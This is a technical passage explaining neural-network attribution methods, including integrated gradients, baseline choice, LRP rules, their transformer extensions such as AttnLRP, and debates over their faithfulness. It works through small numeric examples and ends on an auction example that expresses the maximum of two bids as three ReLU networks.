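In a ReLU network with no biases, integrated gradients from a zero baseline reduces to gradient times input. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the sum in every neuron of the first layer by t. No sum changes sign, so every ReLU stays on or off as before. The same holds in each later layer, so f(tx) = t·f(x).

The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from zero to x, and averaging it changes nothing:

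IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

For f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), the gradient is (2, −1) and the scores are 6 and −1, which add up to the output of 5. One gradient evaluation is enough to compute these scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that a basic form of LRP also equals gradient times input when ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, so it gives the same scores here.

This rule does not apply to the saturated function, which contains two constants, or to most trained networks, which have biases. In a network without biases, it applies to the logit but not to the probability, because the softmax function is not proportional to its inputs.

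### The axioms and the dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, because they found that experiments could not separate a flawed attribution method from a flawed model or from the effects of altering the input. Besides completeness and implementation invariance, they used four:

- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this for the saturated function.
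- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

They then claimed, in two steps, that the method is unique. First, only path methods, which integrate derivatives along some path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Second, the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, could also satisfy the axioms.

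Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first step is false as stated. It relied on a theorem about sharing costs, where more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't have these restrictions, so the axioms also allow paths that double back. For example, take the function x₁x₂ and a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then goes through (1, 0) again to end at (1, 1). This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores satisfy completeness, but x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

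They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative score. With this axiom, the remaining methods are exactly the averages over paths on which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value.

The second step also had a gap. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values at both ends of the path, so a path can satisfy it by being straight in those cases and bending in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring that the scores stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among single paths that never turn back, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

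They also give characterisations that don't assume a single path. One relies on proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients meets this requirement by dividing the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously right for the inputs of a machine-learning model. They also think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best for all purposes. The corrected theorems therefore single out integrated gradients only if one accepts the extra axioms.

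### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. For object recognition, they use a black image. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because an imperceptible change to a photograph of a microscope could reduce its score for "elephant" to zero. Attributions that used the altered photograph as the baseline could then reflect its features.

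With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel in the input a score of zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem when a network recognises a blackbird by its colour. One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline.

Cui and Fan reject the rule that the baseline's output should be near zero, citing object detectors as a counterexample. A detector returns box coordinates as well as class scores, and the one they tested, DETR, still returns boxes for a black image. A coordinate of zero marks the edge of the picture, not the absence of an object. They argue that the baseline can be chosen freely, whatever its output, because the attribution explains the difference between that output and the output for the actual input, as completeness implies. Their preference for an all-zero image is harder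 to defend in general, given the blackbird example.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) applies integrated gradients to classifiers of microscope slides of tissue. These classifiers receive each slide as a set of patches, which another network has converted into lists of numbers. A baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning to such a classifier, the average patch resembles the most common class, and a random patch may come from the same class as the slide. The paper therefore takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours, so that the attribution explains what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue.

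They also change the quantity being explained to the squared distance between the logits at the input and at the baseline. By their measures, this highlighted more informative regions on three cancer datasets. But the total attribution is then positive whether the evidence for a tumour rises or falls, so a positive score doesn't necessarily mean that a patch supports the diagnosis.

### Averaging over baselines

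Expected gradients, introduced by Erion and colleagues, avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging over examples from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) ]

Here x′ is a random training example and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Each gradient evaluation can use a new pair, so 200 evaluations cover 200 baselines. A black pixel can now get a nonzero score, because it differs from the same pixel in most other images.

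The expected gradients scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues show that versions of sensitivity and symmetry also carry over. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), if the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely, x₁ gets ¼ and x₂ gets ¾, the averages of their scores from the two baselines. With a limited number of random draws, the scores are estimates and their sum is only approximately right.

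The choice of training examples still matters, because averaging over all patients explains why one patient's risk differs from the average patient's, rather than from a healthy person's, which requires averaging over healthy patients.

### Noisy gradients

In deep networks, the gradient can change erratically between almost identical inputs, which researchers call the shattered gradient effect. Samek and colleagues illustrate it with successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of VGG-16's score for "barbell" changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did.

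SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradient over copies of the input with small random changes ε:

SmoothGrad(x) = E[ ∇f(x + ε) ]

As Sarpong and Commey explain, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. It is not complete, and it does little about saturation. For the saturated function at x = 2, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.5 bring the input below 1 only about 2% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.02. Samek and colleagues combine SmoothGrad's averaging with integrated gradients by averaging integrated gradients over several random paths.

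Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, try to reduce noise without extra computation. They average over baselines drawn from the straight line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that, when the draws are uniform, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by t, the fraction of the way from the original baseline to the input, so gradients near that baseline count for little. If the noise at different points is uncorrelated, the variance of the scores falls to one third, which they confirmed by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three simple functions.

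Part of this gain comes from shrinking the scores. On a linear model, weighting by t halves every score but only reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 58% of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the scores. The method also loses standard completeness and gives little weight to the part of the path where a saturated function changes. In the example at x = 2, the score is ¼ instead of 1.

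### Other paths

The total attribution is the same for every path between two points, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. For the function x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, and the reverse order gives it all to x₁. Averaging the attributions from these two paths gives the Shapley values, while the straight line used by integrated gradients raises both features together.

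Some variants change the path to improve the heatmap. Guided integrated gradients adapts its path to the gradients along the way to accumulate less noise. Sarpong and Commey note that this method stays complete but no longer preserves symmetry. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step, so there is no need to choose a baseline colour. Points on any of these paths, or on the original straight line, can be off-distribution inputs.

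A path through the inputs also traces a path through the activations inside the network, so the change in output can be divided among internal neurons. This requires structural access. Lundstrom and colleagues applied this method to a picture with two traffic lights and removed the 1% of neurons in one layer that contributed most to the scores around the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the attributions moved to the left-hand light.

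### Words and tokens

Text has no natural path from baseline to input, because nothing lies halfway between two words. Integrated gradients therefore follows a line between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts tokens into. Almost none of the points on this line are embeddings of actual words. A token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

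The usual baseline, an embedding of zeros, is not a word either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, though this may not hold for a particular model. They did get useful results with it on a network that predicts what type of answer a question requires. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer, which revealed an accidental correlation in the data.

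In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) test baselines inside the layers of BERT, where each token's representation draws on the others through attention. They compared scores for a whole layer with scores computed separately for its two parts and then combined. The choice of baseline for the attention part mattered most, and using the representation of the token being explained as the baseline for every token worked best. This makes that token's own score exactly zero, as with the blackbird's black pixels, so Suzuki and colleagues have to estimate it another way. Their test measures whether the scores are consistent with each other, not whether they are faithful.

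Integrated gradients also needs more access to the model when the inputs are tokens. An interface that accepts only text provides no derivatives with respect to embeddings, and a user can't submit an embedding that lies between two words, so the provider has to expose the embedding layer.

### Estimating the derivatives with queries

For images and tables of numbers, one can estimate the gradient at each point on the path from queries alone, by changing one feature at a time by a small amount h. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 50 steps take about 7.5 million queries, which would take about two hours at a thousand queries per second. With gradient access, the same 50 steps take 50 forward and backward passes.

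Grouping pixels into patches makes it practical. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 patches, so 50 steps take 50 × 197 = 9,850 queries, or about ten seconds at the same speed. RISE also takes thousands of queries per image. To estimate a patch's score, one moves all its pixels slightly further along the line from baseline to input. By the chain rule, the result is the sum of those pixels' integrated gradients, so grouping lowers the resolution of the scores without changing what they mean.

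A larger h makes the estimate less sensitive to rounding in the interface, but if h is too large, the change in output divided by h no longer approximates the derivative. In the extreme case, where a single step returns a patch fully to its baseline and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, the calculation becomes ordinary occlusion.

### Models without useful derivatives

A decision tree compares features with thresholds and returns a fixed value for each combination of results. Its output changes only by jumping at thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x is greater than 1 and 0 otherwise. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the integrated gradients score is also zero. Completeness fails because the function is not continuous.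 Adding more steps doesn't help, but comparing the total of the scores with the change in output reveals the problem.

Random forests and other combinations of trees have the same problem, because a sum of flat pieces is also flat between its jumps. Methods that only compare outputs still work on these models. Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, an efficient alternative that needs access to the trees' structure. It uses the branches to compute exact Shapley values without going through every set of features.

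## Layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs the layers and weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes a network's output score back through its layers. It therefore depends on the network's internal structure, whereas occlusion and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Samek and colleagues compare LRP to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

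### The forward and backward passes

The forward pass is an ordinary prediction in which one stores the activation of every neuron. In a ReLU network, neuron k computes a sum zₖ and an activation aₖ from the activations aⱼ of the neurons below it, the weights wⱼₖ that connect them and its bias bₖ:

zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ and aₖ = max(0, zₖ)

In the backward pass, the relevance of the output neuron is the score itself. Each neuron then divides its relevance Rₖ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to zₖ. This is the rule LRP-0:

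Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

For example, take a network without biases that has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output f = 2h₁ + h₂. At the input (1, 2), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 3 and the output is 5. h₁ contributes 2 to the output and h₂ contributes 3, so these are their relevances. Within h₁, x₁ contributes 3 and x₂ contributes −2, so the relevance of 2 is split into 6 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The relevance of h₂ is split into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 7 and x₂ gets −2, which add up to the output of 5.

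### Conservation and biases

Without biases, the fractions aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ for any active neuron k add up to 1. Summing the rule over all neurons j therefore gives

Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ · Σⱼ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) = Σₖ Rₖ

Each layer has the same total relevance as the one above, so the input scores add up to f(x).

If a neuron has a bias, its inputs' fractions add up to 1 − bₖ/zₖ, and the bias gets the remaining bₖ/zₖ. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a bias of −2, so the sum is 2. If the neuron's relevance is also 2, the inputs get 3 and 1, which is twice the neuron's relevance in total, and the bias gets −2. A bias can also get all the relevance, as in the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the hidden neuron is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. LRP-0 then gives x a score of 0, whereas integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives it 1.

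Bach and colleagues treat each bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1, so the total is still right if these neurons are counted. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to keep all the relevance on the inputs: divide the bias's share equally among them, or leave the bias out of the calculation. Both preserve the total, but equal division ignores how much each input contributed.

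### LRP-0 is gradient times input

To see what LRP-0 computes, write each relevance as an activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. The rule then becomes

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ / zₖ) · cₖ

For a ReLU neuron that is on, aₖ / zₖ is 1. Neurons that are off have no relevance and drop out. What remains is the chain rule for derivatives. The factor at the output is 1, so the factor at each input is the derivative of the output, and

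Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the example, the gradient at (1, 2) is (7, −1), which again gives scores of 7 and −2. If the network has biases, the formula is the same, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

Applying LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network therefore provides no information beyond what gradient access would give, and the scores are as noisy as the gradient. Access to the layers and weights is useful because it allows other LRP rules.

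### Rules that reduce noise

LRP-0 gives extreme scores when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they get scores of 100 and −99. Three other rules limit this effect.

LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

A tiny ε only prevents division by zero. A larger one absorbs relevance, mostly in neurons whose sums are small.

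LRP-γ increases the positive weights, written wⱼₖ⁺, by a factor of 1 + γ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Samek and colleagues consider this rule well suited to the lower convolutional layers of image networks, and LRP-0 or LRP-ε to other layers. They also show that LRP-γ acts like a smoothed chain rule. Its effect is similar to SmoothGrad's, but it needs only one backward pass.

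LRP-αβ divides positive and negative contributions separately, with α − β = 1:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ α · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ − β · (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σⱼ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ ] · Rₖ

The user can choose how much negative relevance to allow. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0, so the software has to handle that case separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. This version is also called the z⁺ rule, and LRP-γ approaches it as γ grows.

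The scores for the neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 show how much the choice matters:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Conservation cannot decide between these rules, because four of the five satisfy it.

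### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition in 2017 to justify such rules. The method treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it and expands this function around a root point, a set of activations at which the relevance is zero. Each linear term of the expansion is the relevance passed to one neuron below.

A neuron's exact relevance depends on all the layers above it in a complicated way, so the method replaces neuron k's relevance with aₖcₖ, where aₖ is its activation and cₖ is treated as a constant. Neuron j then receives wⱼₖ(aⱼ − ãⱼ)cₖ from neuron k, where ãⱼ is neuron j's activation at the root point.

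The choice of root point determines the rule. In the earlier example, h₁ = 3x₁ − x₂ has a relevance of 2 at (1, 2), so its factor is 2. Shrinking both inputs at the same rate gives the root point (0, 0) and the terms 6 and −4, as in LRP-0. Shrinking x₁, which has the positive weight, at twice the rate of x₂ gives the root point (0.5, 1.5) and the terms 3 and −1, as in LRP-γ with γ = 1.

This root point is closer to the actual input, which is an argument for LRP-γ. But the theory permits many root points, and cₖ isn't really constant. Deep Taylor decomposition explains where the rules come from, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores are faithful.

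DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it compares the input with a baseline. It runs the network on both and propagates the differences in activation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) describes it as backpropagation with finite differences in place of derivatives. For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the hidden neuron's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation from 1 to 0, so its average slope is ½. Multiplying this slope by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

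### What one must be able to read

Running LRP requires the following:

- **Activations.** One needs the activation of every neuron for the input being explained, so somebody must run the model and record its internal values.
- **Weights and biases.** These must be available as numbers, together with the connections they belong to.
- **The sequence of layers.** One has to know which layer feeds which, including any branches that skip layers and rejoin later.
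- **Batch normalisation in a suitable form.** This operation rescales a neuron's sum using statistics from training. After training, it computes s(z − μ)/σ + t with fixed constants, so one can fold it into the layer before it by multiplying the weights by s/σ and replacing the bias b with s(b − μ)/σ + t.
- **A rule for every operation.** A single operation without a rule stops the backward pass.

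Folding leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change LRP scores because the scores depend on how the network is written. Once LRP is set up, each explanation takes little computation. Samek and colleagues measured it at about three forward passes.

### Rewriting other models as networks

Some models without layers are mathematically equivalent to networks with layers. Finding such a network without retraining is called neuralisation. Samek and colleagues describe it for kernel k-means, which groups data points into clusters. The log-odds that a point belongs to a cluster can be written as a linear layer followed by layers that compute soft maximums and minimums. LRP first finds the competing clusters that matter most, then the most important data points within them, and finally the features.

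Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, do the same for two kinds of classifier. One is the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which compares an input with stored training examples called support vectors. Suppose there is one support vector for the positive class at 2 and one for the negative class at 0. The classifier's output might be

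f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²) − exp(−x²)

At x = 2, the output is 0.98 but its derivative is only 0.07, because the function levels off near its support vectors. The sign of f depends only on which support vector is closer. One can therefore compare the squared distances directly:

x² − (x − 2)² = 4x − 4

The squares of x cancel, which leaves a linear function with the same decision boundary, x = 1, and a slope of 4 everywhere. With more support vectors, the network has one such linear neuron for each pair of opposite-class vectors. A soft maximum over the positive class and a soft minimum over the negative class combine the neurons' outputs.

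The rewritten network makes the same decisions as the original but returns different numbers. At x = 2 it outputs 4 instead of 0.98, and the LRP scores divide up the 4, not the original output. This matters little to someone who wants to know why an input fell on one side of the decision boundary.

The other classifier is k-nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the k most similar training examples. As with decision trees, its output changes only in jumps, so gradient methods don't work on it. The equivalent network again compares pairs of opposite-class examples. The model consists of its training examples, so structural access means access to the training data, which a hospital, for instance, may be unable to grant.

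Bley and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets by removing features in order of importance and recording how soon the classification changed. On the support vector machines, LRP ranked first or second on eight datasets. On the nearest-neighbour models, it beat occlusion and sampled Shapley values on nine. An explanation took about as much computation as two predictions. The comparison was not a very demanding test of LRP, since the Shapley values used only ten random orders and integrated gradients only ten steps. Applying gradient times input to the rewritten network instead of the original model also improved its scores on every support vector machine, so the rewriting helps even without the LRP rules.

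### Why transformers break the standard rules

Most language models and many image models are transformers. Their central operation is attention, which lets each token draw on information from others. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It multiplies queries by keys, applies softmax to turn the results into attention weights A, and uses these weights to average the values V. The output is the matrix product O = A·V.

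The standard rules assume that a neuron adds up inputs multiplied by fixed weights. Achtibat and colleagues identify several operations that do not work this way and give a rule for each.

**Softmax.** If all N inputs to softmax are zero, each output is 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues found that earlier rules, which forced all the relevance onto the inputs, could be numerically unstable. They let a bias absorb the remainder. If xᵢ is an input and sᵢ the corresponding output, the rule is

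Rᵢ(in) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ(out) − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ(out))

For inputs of 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1, the first input gets 0.27 and the bias absorbs 0.73.

**Matrix products and gates.** In the attention product A·V, both factors depend on the input, so neither is a fixed weight. For a product ab, gradient times input assigns ab to each factor, which counts the output twice. *AttnLRP* assigns half to each factor, which is also its Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The same rule applies to gates, which multiply one signal by another to control how much of the first passes through.

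**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean from a token's numbers and divides the results by the standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the output almost unchanged, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero and the bias absorbs more than 99% of the relevance. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the standard deviation as a constant, so that relevance passes through the division unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point. The rule ignores any influence a number has through the standard deviation.

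Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing tokens or image patches from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measuring the area between the two output curves. For question answering, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer.

| Model and task | Integrated gradients | LRP rules of Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, image classification (area) | 1.54 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
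| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews (area) | 1.23 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia (area) | 4.05 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, question answering (accuracy) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering (accuracy) | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Only some of these gains come from the new attention rules. On the image model, combining Ali and colleagues' treatment of attention with LRP-γ already raised the area from 2.53 to 6.06, so most of the improvement came from suppressing noise. The new rules mattered far more on Mixtral, which uses softmax and gates to send each token through a few of several subnetworks. The question-answering test also assumes that a model relied on the marked answer if it answered correctly, which may not always be true.

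LRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model. In the small language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron that was highly relevant when the model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They switched it off and strongly activated another neuron, found with a prompt about sweets. The model then placed ice bears in "the candy store". This supports their interpretation of the two neurons, but it is a single hand-picked example.

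### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to this information. Some transformers add a position vector to each token's embedding. If one number in the embedding is 3, the corresponding number in the position vector is 1 and their sum has a relevance of 4, then LRP-0 gives 3 to the embedding and 1 to the position. Earlier methods dropped the 1, so they did not conserve total relevance.

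Many newer language models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation, separately in every layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its positions in all layers. The rules conserve relevance, but the final scores don't add up to the output because this sum leaves out negative relevance.

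They compared the method with AttnLRP by masking tokens. On LLaMA 2-7B, trained to classify film reviews, the method reduced an error measure from 7.63 to 6.52, about 15%. With LLaMA 3-8B, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions and about 3% on next-token prediction. For Tiny-LLaMA, the full method reduced the error by 39%. The 51% improvement the paper reports for that model is from a variant that uses positions alone.

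Results on DeiT, an image transformer, were mixed. Masking the least relevant patches first affected the model less than with AttnLRP, which is the better result on this test. Masking the most relevant patches first gave worse results than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons. Position relevance alone often did about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that it is important and that earlier methods were wrong to leave it out.

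### One rule for each operation

Software for LRP usually has a rule for each type of layer, so each new architecture needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which instead has rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It works backwards through the graph of operations that libraries such as PyTorch already keep for automatic differentiation.

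The graph stores only the values needed to compute derivatives. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, so the library does not keep their values, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between a and b. When values are missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues along the graph until it reaches a stored value. It uses that value to recompute the missing ones and then completes the postponed step.

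With rules for 47 types of operation, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including language, image and speech models. The 25 it missed were of two types. Lee and Millan Arias tested the quality of the scores on four of the models. On the image network VGG16, the area between the deletion curves was 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP library. On the transformer ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46. In question answering, the top-scoring token was in the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. It was in the model's own answer 97.5% and 98.6% of the time, and these figures are more relevant for explaining the model.

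DynamicLRP removes most of the programming work for a new architecture, but someone still has to choose the rules. For ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias imitated AttnLRP's settings by hand. They set γ to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, skipped the softmax, and sent relevance only through the last matrix product in each attention block. They used the AttnLRP rules for Flan-T5 but not for RoBERTa. Nearly every operation has a rule, but the coverage figure doesn't measure whether the rule is a good one for that model. For 11 of the 15 models, including the state-space model Mamba, the paper reports no faithfulness test.

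DynamicLRP needs as much access to the model as other forms of LRP. Someone who has loaded a model into PyTorch to compute gradients already has the computation graph and stored values it requires, but a customer of a service that returns only gradients has neither.

### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

An explanation of a classifier's decision should depend on the last layers, because they determine the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues show that under several popular propagation rules, the explanation hardly depends on those layers.

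Each backward step of layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies the relevances by a matrix. Under the z⁺ rule, this matrix has no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices pushes all the columns of the product towards the same direction, under fairly mild conditions. The relevances at the bottom then form nearly the same pattern whatever relevance one starts with at the top, up to a scale factor. Heatmaps usually don't show this factor because they show only relative values.

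Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second passes on 30% and 70%. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split one layer down is 0.8 to 0.2. If it starts at the second, the split is 0.3 to 0.7. Each further layer halves the difference, and after ten layers both splits are within 0.001 of 0.6 to 0.4, so the split no longer shows which neuron the relevance came from.

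Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on 200 images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network:

- They explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. Under the converging rules, the two heatmaps were almost identical. In one picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".
- They replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top. Adebayo and colleagues had introduced this parameter-randomisation test in 2018. Some heatmaps stayed similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers.
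- They started the backward pass from two random sets of relevances and measured how closely the results lined up. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation rules they tested.

LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not converge. LRP-0 follows the gradient, and DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP-αβ still converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, but less strongly on VGG-16 with α = 5 and β = 4, which gave noisier maps. Using LRP-0 for the top layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutions helped only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions but couldn't change the details within them.

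The objection therefore concerns only some LRP rules. It does not directly apply to AttnLRP on language models, which uses LRP-ε. It is a greater concern for LRP-γ with a large γ, which comes close to the z⁺ rule.

Binder and colleagues, who include some of the developers of LRP, replied in 2023 that parameter randomisation is a poor way to rank methods, because a map of noise changes every time and so passes the test easily. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the activations below unchanged, and strongly active neurons tend to affect the output even through random weights, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its pattern. This is a good reason not to require completely different maps after randomisation, but it does not explain the cat and dog example, where the network was intact and only the class changed.

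In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), Binder and colleagues analyse LRP-β, which is LRP-αβ with α = 1 + β. They prove that if the relevance at the output is 1, the positive relevance t layers down can't add up to more than

2ᵗ⁻¹ · (1 + β)ᵗ

Negative relevance has a similar limit. For β = 1 and ten layers, the limit on positive relevance is about 524,000, which is loose but holds for any weights. The corresponding limit for gradients grows with the size of the weights. This stability has been compared to gradient clipping, which caps the size of gradients.

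The bounds show that the scores cannot grow without limit as the weights grow, but they do not show whether the scores reflect the later layers. The paper's experiments are more relevant to the dispute. On three image networks and 1,000 test images, faithfulness in a deletion test got worse when β was too high or γ too low. For the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny, a γ of 10 was too low and 1,000 was suitable. These results favour settings with little negative relevance, whereas Sixt and colleagues consider negative relevance essential for keeping information about the class.

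Both findings can be true, because a deletion test on photographs with one main object gives a good score to a map that finds the object, even if the map would look the same for another class. Users of these settings can check whether the map changes with the class by explaining a second class for the same image and comparing the two maps, which takes only one more backward pass.

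## How the form of a network changes a propagated explanation

Because LRP follows a network's neurons and weights, its scores can differ between networks that return the same output for every input.

The difference can be large. In an example from Letzgus and colleagues, two bidders take part in an auction and the highest bid sets the price. If the bids are x = (1100, 900), the price is max(x₁, x₂) = 1100. The baseline is zero for both bids, which represents an auction without bidders.

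### Scores that depend only on the function

Occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value already disagree about this auction, although none of them uses the inside of a network.

- Occlusion gives (200, 0). Without the first bid the price falls to 900, and without the second it stays at 1,100.
- Integrated gradients gives (1100, 0). The first bid is larger at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1100, 900), so the derivative is always 1 for the first bid and 0 for the second.
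- The Shapley value gives (650, 450). The first bid adds 1,100 if it comes first and 200 if it comes second, which averages to 650. The second bid adds 900 or 0, which averages to 450.

The way someone programs the maximum makes no difference to any of these scores.

### The same maximum as three networks

Here are three ReLU networks for the maximum, where (z)⁺ stands for ReLU(z):

A = ½(x₁ + x₂)⁺ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁺ + ½(x₂ − x₁)⁺

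B = (x₂)⁺ + (x₁ − x₂)⁺

C = (x₁)⁺ + (x₂ − x₁)⁺

Network A, which Letzgus and colleagues use, takes the average of the two bids and adds half the gap between them. B starts with the second bid and adds any amount by which the first bid exceeds it. C starts with the first bid instead. All three return the maximum whenever neither bid is negative. (Extra neurons that stay off for positive bids would make them agree on negative numbers too, and these neurons would get no relevance here.)

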